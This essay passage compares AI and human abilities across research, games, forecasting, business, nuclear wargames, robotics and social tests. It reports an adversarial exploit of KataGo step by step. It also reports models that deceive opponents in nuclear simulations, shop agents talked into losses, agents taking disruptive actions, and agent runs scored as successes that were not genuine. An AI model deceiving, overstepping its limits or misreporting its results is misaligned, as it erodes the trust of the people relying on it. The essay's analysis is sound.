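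No system is known to have passed the test, and a fair test is difficult to build. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues have trained Ranke-4B, a family of small language models, on historical text, with one version that stops at 1913. They built that version for studying history, not physics, and trained it on about 80 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the amount used for R1-Zero's base model. If it failed the test, the reason might only be that it had too little training data. A larger model would need more old text than may survive in usable form, and even a few misdated documents could reveal the answer.

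Current models can read far more than any person, and one testimonial in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics. Such problems are stated in concepts that physicists have already chosen. Einstein, however, had to replace the existing concept of gravity as a force, and machines have not yet shown that they can make that kind of change in science.

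### Reasoning, judgement or experiments

In much of science, better reasoning can save only part of the time a project takes. Suppose a biology project needs three months of thinking and nine months of laboratory work. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the thinking to about a day, but the project would still take just over nine months. Even a perfect reasoner would face the same limit, so slow progress in biology is not evidence that people reason nearly as well as machines.

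OpenAI's and Epoch's agents could run their own experiments, but they still did worst at choosing what to try and deciding what the results meant, so lack of access to experiments can't explain AI's weaknesses in research. Judgement is currently the clearest weakness. It partly overlaps with reasoning, as Astra's blank answers show, because reasoning well includes thinking of the explanation that would prove one's conclusion wrong.

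People still seem to choose research projects better than machines do, which is a problem for Moravec's argument, because this skill is as recent as proving theorems and natural selection can hardly have prepared people for it. One could reply that scientific judgement draws on a much older skill. A foraging animal also has to decide when to leave one place for another, with little information and no way to recover lost time. But if any skill at which people still lead can count as old, the evolutionary explanation becomes impossible to test.

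Narayanan's explanation leads to a clearer prediction: models' judgement should improve once developers find a way to score it. Developers could reward a model for picking the past proposals that later succeeded. But the examples would be few and slow to arrive, and nearly all would come from projects that somebody had already judged worth funding.

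## AI results in strategic planning

Strategic planning means choosing a long-term course of action against or among other agents. For example, a company considering opening a factory abroad has to look several steps ahead, which computer scientists call search. It doesn't know everything it needs to, such as its rivals' costs. It also has to win over suppliers and officials and predict how rivals will react. And nobody can list every option or say exactly what counts as success.

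Games let researchers add the difficulties of strategic planning one at a time. Chess and Go mostly require search, poker and Stratego add hidden information, and Diplomacy adds negotiation. All of these games have clear rules, so evidence about planning without clear rules has to come from other sources.

### Chess

Machines first beat the best people at searching through possible moves. In 1997, Deep Blue narrowly beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Free chess programs that run on a laptop are now far stronger than any person.

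Language models have played much worse. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a chess contest between language models that played by text alone, without tools. Chessdom (2025) reported that the organisers estimated its human rating at 1686. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, and on the Elo scale a player with a lead of almost 1,200 points should score about 999 of every 1,000 possible game points. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program built to play like an amateur, and some lost to a player that chose its moves at random. In early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 models led the rankings for chess, poker and Werewolf (a party game of hidden roles) on a Google test platform, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Those rankings compare models only with one another.

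To play chess well, a machine needs a method that suits the game or a lot of practice. *ChessArena* reports that a small model trained on chess came close to much larger reasoning models. Being weak at chess hardly matters in practice for an agent that can run code, since it can use an ordinary chess program.

### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a free Go program based on ideas from AlphaGo Zero, normally beats top professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to defeat it. By playing KataGo repeatedly, this attacker learned to exploit its mistakes without learning to play Go well. After training, it won more than 97% of their games.

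The attack works like this:

1. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own.
2. It loosely surrounds the ring from outside, while securing enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring will win the game.
3. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late to save it.

A person can do the same. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used the trick to beat KataGo even when it examined 100,000 positions before each move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, the kind of head start experts give beginners.

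KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by adding positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers retrained their attacker against the repaired version. The attacker won 56% of games using a larger, oblong ring, although KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move, about 40 times as many as AlphaGo Zero did. The repairs had made the attack harder but hadn't removed the weakness, which a Go program with a quite different network design also had.

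KataGo is still superhuman at winning ordinary games of Go, but not at beating opponents who have studied it. Strategy outside games is usually more like the second task, because opponents look for weaknesses. People have blind spots too, but a professional who lost to the ring once would watch for it in the next game. KataGo doesn't learn between games, and every copy of it has the same fault.

### Bluffing and hidden information

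In chess, the best move depends only on the position. When information is hidden, it also depends on what a player would have done with different cards. Suppose a poker pot holds $100, and Ann is equally likely to have a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose. She can bet another $100. Ben can't see her cards, and must either match the bet or give up the pot. He should always give up if Ann bets only with winning hands, and always match if she bets with every hand. Her best strategy is to bet with all her winning hands and half her losing ones, so that one bet in three is a bluff. Matching then gains Ben $200 a third of the time and costs him $100 the rest of the time, which averages out at zero, the same as giving up.

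This makes self-play difficult, because a program that always switches to the best reply to its own latest strategy repeats the same cycle. It bluffs too often, learns to match every bet, stops bluffing, learns to fold, and starts bluffing again.

Poker programs dealt with hidden cards by tracking every hand that each player might hold. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals this way in 2017. But a player in Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, a board game resembling military chess, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10^33 possible ways. DeepMind's DeepNash still reached the top three on an online platform through self-play alone, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but the best people remained ahead.

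Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, overtook them with a program called Ataraxos. It works in three stages:

1. **Self-play with damping.** A penalty keeps the strategy from swinging to extremes. Training makes big changes while the penalty is strong and smaller ones as it weakens, which stops the strategy from going round in circles.
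2. **Guessing what is hidden.** A second network learns to predict the opponent's pieces. In games of self-play the true answer is on record, so training can correct every guess.
3. **Search.** Before each move, the program uses its guesses to generate possible boards, plays out its options on them, and makes the options that turn out well more likely. It then picks a move at random using those probabilities.

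Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train, played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, whom many players consider the best in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played it 40 times and won twice. Niemeijer had time between games to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him, so their series was a harder test than a single match. But 20 games is far fewer than the attacker in Go needed to find the ring, so Ataraxos could still have a similar flaw.

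Generals.io is a real-time online war game played on a partly hidden map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four GPUs and rewarded only for winning. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These programs learned to bluff without any contact with people, by learning how often to take each action, even though bluffing seems like a social skill. Sokota and colleagues think the same approach will work for many strategic problems, provided that someone can build a fast and accurate simulator, which hardly any real conflict has.

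### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private before each turn, then reveal their orders at the same time. A player needs allies to win, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise.

Self-play is less reliable in a seven-player game. When there are two players and one's gain is the other's loss, a balanced strategy such as Ann's secures the best average result that can be guaranteed against any opponent. There is no such guarantee with seven players. A program that has played only against itself may have learned customs that people don't share, like a driver who learned to keep left and then drives in France.

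Meta's Cicero (2022) learned to play the board game Diplomacy from records of human games. It predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation, chose moves that did well without straying too far from human play, and wrote messages to suit its plan. In 40 anonymous online games it averaged 25.8% of the available points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen further games and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people through its tactics but was poor at deceiving and persuading them.

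Newer language models show a similar gap. *DipLLM* (2025) reports that a model outplayed Cicero after training on 1.5% as much data, but in a version of the game without messages. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared models' negotiating with people's and found that every model fell short at subtler moves such as offering reassurance or sharing personal thoughts. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), 16 general-purpose models played the full game, and even fairly small ones could play it through to a win. They played against other models, so the results don't show how they would do against people.

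The game Diplomacy limits how far premise 4 applies. A machine can win at it without working like a brain, but it has to predict what people will do, and so far that has required human data.

### Forecasting

Even without clear rules, a planner has to judge what will probably happen. Forecasting tournaments test this by asking for probabilities and scoring them once the outcome is known. A common score is the squared error, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

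In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been exceptionally accurate. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for recent news. The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had extrapolated from them.

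Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the people in the comparison had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though superforecasters normally do better in teams. The AI systems might also be copying prediction markets, because ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for some questions, and an earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 entrants reliably beat the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so the people hadn't shown independent insight on these questions either.

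In a separate contest run by Metaculus, AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best systems against the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | AI team's score | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
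| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system in the summer. The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, had its first AI winner in September, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind after AI systems took five of the top ten places in the Cup's August standings (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), though by then he was also working with an AI forecasting company.

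AI has therefore roughly caught up with the best people at forecasting, but has not clearly passed them. Planners also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen *if* something else does. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the remaining challenges. A company deciding whether to cut its prices needs a forecast for each choice, but it can only score the forecast for the choice it makes.

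### Running a business

In 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders stock by email and sets the prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five attempts, while the one person who tried the simulation finished with $844. But in its worst attempt, the model sold nothing. In another, it treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

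A later version of the test lasts a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with about $8,000, roughly an eighth of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs had estimated a good strategy would earn. The individual purchases are easy, but the models lose money by failing to keep to a sensible plan or to bargain hard enough with suppliers.

Real customers made running a business harder. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month in 2025, the shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. A later version mostly made a profit, but when *The Wall Street Journal* tested a version in its newsroom that December, reporters persuaded it to give away nearly everything.

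Large companies have had trouble too. Meta abandoned a plan to reorganise around AI agents, which would have cut some teams by 60%, according to an Ars Technica report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions". The plan was mostly about replacing staff, so it is weak evidence about whether AI could choose a company's strategy.

### Simulated nuclear crises

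In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then secretly chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, including three between copies of the same model, and some games had a deadline.

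| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Some of the play was cunning. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but went far beyond what it had said once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of one game, and its opponent, Gemini, predicted that it would continue to hold back, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack just before the deadline. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 might be using empty threats to hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

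The options included eight kinds of concession, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". Never conceding also looks like bad strategy, because concessions are one of the main ways out of a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, ended in 1962 after the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

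The games don't show how people would have played, and there were too few to rank the models confidently. The rules also occasionally replaced a model's choice, at random, with a more aggressive one. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened this way, which gave a critical essay its title, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*.

Other simulations have produced different results. League and Dawson expected escalation after reading Payne, but in the first wargame of *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), two AI-led nuclear powers got through a border crisis without going to war. The language of the question can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models in Japanese, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often than in English.

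In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put thousands of versions of 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each. In the scenarios about escalation, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. All five answers matched for only 43% of these questions. That is far more agreement than chance would produce, but a government that asked twice might still get two different recommendations, which is a serious fault in an adviser.

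The closest comparison with people is an older study, *Human vs. Machine*, in which Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts play through a crisis between the United States and China, and compared their choices with those of language models. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected the models' answers. Nobody can say whether the experts' choices were right, so there is no score to compare. These experiments therefore show what models tend to do, but not whether a machine is a better strategist than a person.

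### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then uses the way an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer to find the length at which it succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

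If that rate continued from Claude Opus 4.6, agents would reach tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a length that some models may have passed by May 2026. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on 5 of those. Metavert reports that on the longest tasks, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes because they were not genuine.

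The length of a task is only part of what makes planning hard. METR's tasks have precise instructions and automatic scoring, and nobody is trying to make the agent fail. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. METR's measure shows that agents can now pursue a goal through many steps, which is necessary for strategy but far from sufficient.

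### Is strategy an old skill?

Moravec's argument implies that machines should surpass people at strategy early if it evolved recently, and late if it is old and valuable. There is a good case that it is old. In the 1970s the primatologist Frans de Waal watched a struggle for power among chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. Luit, a strong male, overthrew the ageing leader, Yeroen. Yeroen could no longer win alone, so he backed a younger male, Nikkie. Nikkie took over from Luit, and Yeroen regained much of his access to females.

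According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named in 1988, primates evolved their intelligence largely for this kind of manoeuvring. DeCasien and colleagues later found that diet seems to explain primate brain size better than group size does, but selection could have refined political skill without enlarging the brain. If apes were forming coalitions before the human and chimpanzee lines split, the skill is at least six million years old. Political skill also affects how many offspring an animal has, so it meets both of Erdil's conditions for a highly tuned ability.

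Erdil reached the opposite conclusion about management. He argued that running a very large organisation is a new skill and that people are particularly bad at it, citing how much senior managers differ in their ability to lead a company. He expected AI to make management much more productive but thought people would keep the top jobs for legal and social reasons.

Both may be right, because they describe different work. The head of a company with 100,000 employees can't know everyone, as Yeroen knew his group, and has to rely on budgets, reports and forecasts, which apes don't need. But the same person also has to win over a dozen directors and rivals face to face, and Yeroen's kind of political skill is still useful for that. On this view, machines should surpass people at the calculating side of strategy well before the political side.

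The results mostly fit that order. Programs are far ahead of people at search and at handling hidden information, and roughly level with the best human forecasters. They have been weakest at persuading people and at resisting persuasion. Bluffing is an exception. According to the Machiavellian hypothesis, evolution refined the human ability to deceive rivals, yet a poker program was beating top professionals by 2017, long before AI caught up with the best forecasters. Narayanan's explanation covers this exception, because a poker program finds out at once whether it won. The Machiavellian hypothesis would need a further argument, such as that bluffing at cards takes no understanding of the other player.

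His explanation also accounts for the rest of the order. A program can play millions of games of Stratego against itself, but it can't negotiate with millions of real people, and a forecaster may have to wait months to learn whether a prediction was right. The two explanations disagree most clearly about large-scale management. Moravec's argument suggests that machines will overtake people at it fairly soon, because the skill is so new. If progress depends mainly on feedback, management should be one of the last parts of strategy where this happens, since a company's plan can take ten years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun those years to test a different plan.

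## AI results in perception, movement, social understanding and unfamiliar tasks

Moravec's argument also predicts that machines will have the most trouble with seeing, moving and understanding other people, because natural selection has worked on those skills the longest. Narayanan replies in AI as Normal Technology that nobody has tested this pattern, and that it mostly reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting.

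### How the choice of tasks can create the paradox

Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is. Programmers solve thousands of them without anyone remarking on it. Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, because they make so little progress on them. Other tasks are easy for one and hard for the other. Football is a good research problem because it is easy for people but hard for AI. Searching the web makes a good product because AI can easily do what people find hard.

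Suppose that there are 100 tasks of each kind:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | a = 100 | b = 100 |
| **Hard for people** | c = 100 | d = 100 |

The correlation for a table like this is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With 100 tasks in every cell, ad equals bc and the correlation is zero, so we can't predict whether a task is hard for AI from whether it is hard for people. If researchers ignore a and d, where people and machines agree, the correlation becomes −10,000 / 10,000, or −1, which is the paradox in its strongest form. If they include one in ten of the tasks in a and d, the correlation is still −0.82.

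This undermines the general rule that whatever people find hard is easy for machines. But it doesn't explain why the tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines are so often old ones, such as catching a ball or picking up a cup. A better test would compare two skills that people find equally easy, one old and one recent. Literate adults read print and follow speech without effort, though writing is a recent invention. Ray Kurzweil's reading machine read printed books aloud in 1976, while computers first matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations in about 2016. That order fits Moravec's view, but print is also much more uniform than speech, and one pair of skills isn't enough to confirm it.

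A fair sample of tasks would have to come from a list made for another purpose. One candidate is O*NET, a US government database that breaks jobs down into about 19,000 tasks. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated how much language models could speed up each task. Better-paid jobs tended to get higher ratings, as Moravec might expect, but jobs that rely heavily on science and critical thinking got lower ones. These ratings were judgements rather than test results. In 2025 OpenAI tested models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in a benchmark called GDPval, but it chose occupations in which people work mostly at a computer, which leaves out movement.

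Nobody seems to have tested people and machines on a fair sample of tasks. Even a sample drawn from O*NET, the US database of occupations, would be skewed, because it would leave out things nobody is paid to do, such as recognising their own mother, and because tasks such as adding up columns of figures disappear from jobs once machines can do them.

### Seeing and driving

Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that the main ideas behind those networks already existed when Moravec published *Mind Children*, and that researchers were waiting for fast enough chips. By the end of 2015, the best network misclassified 3.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 5% for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had practised the task.

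Machines matched people at naming objects, which is only part of seeing, about a decade before they proved theorems that had defeated the best mathematicians. On Moravec's account, vision should have been among the last skills machines matched, because it is one of the oldest.

Driving combines sight with quick decisions about movement. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash record of the company's driverless cars over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury. The human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, so this doesn't show that the cars are safer than the best drivers. Waymo maps its service areas in advance and fits its cars with laser sensors, and it needed more than 15 years of testing on public roads to get this far.

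### Hands and legs

In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks. A model had five practice attempts at each task, then faced ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, against 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. It made no mistakes when adding a number on an abacus or playing a given tune on a toy piano. But no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. Artificial Analysis gives no human scores, but few adults would fail at either chore.

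That looks like Moravec's paradox within a single robot, except that the robot did some kinds of movement well. Astra was also perfect at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation test.

Walking is a very old skill, and Moravec listed mobility among the things that are hard for machines. It became much easier for robots once engineers could simulate it and score it automatically. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes by running thousands of simulated copies at once. In 2023 a drone called Swift, which had also learned mainly in simulation, won 15 of its 25 races against three champion human pilots. Cloth is much harder to simulate because it can crumple in so many ways. Narayanan's point about feedback fits these results better than the age of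 each skill does. Age can't explain why laundry is harder for robots than walking, since legs are older than skilled hands.

Progress on real robots sped up in the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one rating and compares each new leader with π0, the best system of October 2024. For two years, the leader's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's odds are about 100 to 1. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of systems designed for robots.

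The same models still fail at most difficult tasks. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground, which evaluates robot systems commercially, calculates that the success rate would reach about nine in ten within a year at the recent pace, though that pace is based on only three months, and about one in four at the older pace.

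Poor hardware can't be the whole problem. In 2024 Zipeng Fu and colleagues at Stanford University built a two-armed robot that could cook and do laundry when a person steered it by remote control.

Language models control robots largely by writing code, and they do well when they can work out a program in advance. Programs developed with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on a pair of real robot arms, with no help from the model during the trials (EconoTimes, *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials*, 2026). In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's staff had tried to get a robot dog to do a series of tasks. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report that Claude Opus 4.7 completed the same tasks alone, about 20 times faster than the fastest human team. Less than a year before, Claude Opus 4.1 had got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Because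 the people were also programming the dog, the comparison measured programming skill rather than agility. Ilie and colleagues say that language models are far from having solved robotics.

Moravec thought that reasoning rests on sensorimotor knowledge, but these machines use reasoning to work out how to move. That may help explain why they are so slow, since they write programs for tasks like loading a dishwasher, which people do with little deliberate reasoning. Reasoning may not explain all the recent gains, though, because Astra controls robots much better than its coding scores would predict. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots.

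Erdil's forecast that manual trades would take longer to automate than abstract mathematics has been right so far. But Narayanan had warned that Moravec's paradox gives "false comfort" about robotics, because a breakthrough could come at any time. By November 2026, anyone who had relied on the paradox in August would have been badly surprised.

### Understanding other people

Language models do well on the tests that psychologists use to measure social understanding. Herrmann and colleagues concluded from comparing toddlers and apes that people are specialised for this ability. If they are right, it should be especially difficult for machines, so the models' results are unexpected.

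In a classic test of whether children understand false beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who understand that Sally's belief is now wrong predict that she will look in the basket, but most children under four say the box. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 and 1,907 people tests that included stories like this. The model did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas. It usually seemed to identify the embarrassing remark but did not say definitely that the speaker had made it unknowingly.

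Success on such stories may not reflect much understanding. In 2023 Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3.5 often failed after small changes, such as making the container transparent. The original stories appear in many textbooks, so a model could learn the usual answer without tracking what Sally can see.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five tests about emotions. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the correct answer is that Alfonso probably feels relief. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies of the tests.

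| Test | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best response to a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| Working out what someone feels, short stories | 78% | 60% |
| Working out what someone feels, mixed emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Managing one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

The gaps are widest on the two tests about work, but people answered those by saying what they *would* think or do, not what would be best. They may have been honestly describing their bad habits. On the test of managing one's own emotions, people chose two thoughts from a list of four that included two helpful ones. Random choices would average 50%, so the human score of 56% probably reflects how people react to an ungrateful boss more than what they know.

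The other three tests are fairer, and the models still lead by 18 to 26 points. Some of the questions might have been in the models' training data, because the questions for all three tests are available online. The questions about managing one's own emotions are under copyright, though, and the models did well on those too. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) also found that models can beat people at judging how to act in social situations.

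All of these tests are in writing. Schlegel and colleagues did not use one test battery's section on reading emotions from nonverbal cues. In a real conversation, a person has to notice a change of tone or an awkward silence and respond within a second or two, without a list of four possible responses to choose from.

Language models have also done well in live text conversations. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then say which was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. In the same year, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was often more persuasive than a human opponent in short debates when given a few facts about the person it was addressing.

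Five minutes with a stranger is an easy test compared with what human social life requires. People have to keep allies for years and notice when someone is using them. Claude failed to notice when reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* were using it.

The supply of human examples explains these results better than the age of the skill or how quickly attempts can be scored, neither of which would have predicted them. Novels, letters and advice columns describe feelings in detail, while hardly any text records how hard fingers press on a wet towel. Language models probably learned social understanding from what people wrote about it. Moravec could therefore accept the test results and still claim that evolution refined social understanding, but he would have to add that a machine can acquire an evolved skill by training on text.

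### Learning an unfamiliar game

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around new tasks, so that a machine can't simply have read the answers. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, the first grid in each pair might contain a single blue square, and the second a blue column through the same place. The examples contain all the information a solver needs, so the test measures how well the solver finds the rule.

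The ARC-AGI-2 organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual contest for AI programs rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and set the standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model loses points for using more actions than that, so trying everything at random lowers its score.

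People can solve all the games. The best models of the spring scored below 1%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found from 160 replays that they often understood what a single action did but formed a false picture of the game as a whole. Six months later, the scores looked entirely different:

| Model | Score with only its own notes | Score with its reasoning preserved |
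|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better at games that ordinary people can finish when it could keep its earlier reasoning. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's set-up also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record of long games. The model's score tripled, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Much of its apparent weakness at learning had come from losing its earlier reasoning, which engineers could fix without making it any better at seeing or moving. Its poor results in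 the standard set-up had seemed a perfect case of Moravec's paradox, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

Part of the rise in scores may come from a change in the rules. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that the organisers originally compared models with the second-best human player on each level, then switched to more typical play because a single lucky run could set the standard. The change is too small to account for the whole rise from 0.43% to 99.9%, but it affects what the top scores mean. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore did better than a typical member of the public, but not necessarily better than the best players.

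The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the people earned about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Learning a game in fewer actions than most people need is impressive, because the brain has looked strongest at learning from little data. But Astra was trained on far more text than any person could read. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

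### Do machines need a more brain-like design?

Some critics think current AI designs lack something brains have, and that machines will not fully match people without it. If they are right, premise 4 may be true of mathematics but not of much else.

LeCun proposes a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of an action. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, presumably because the teenager already knows how objects move. In his view, predicting text can't supply this knowledge, because most of it never appears in text. He prefers systems that learn from video by predicting what will happen in general terms rather than every pixel. In 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it could pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new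 places 65% to 80% of the time.

The games are good evidence against the claim that language models can't build world models. While playing, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact algebra to record where objects were and how they interacted. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat and for moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened. That is a world model by LeCun's definition, but it covers only a small grid that changes one turn at a time. Nobody can describe a pile of laundry as compactly, so LeCun's case is now much stronger for physical work than for planning in general.

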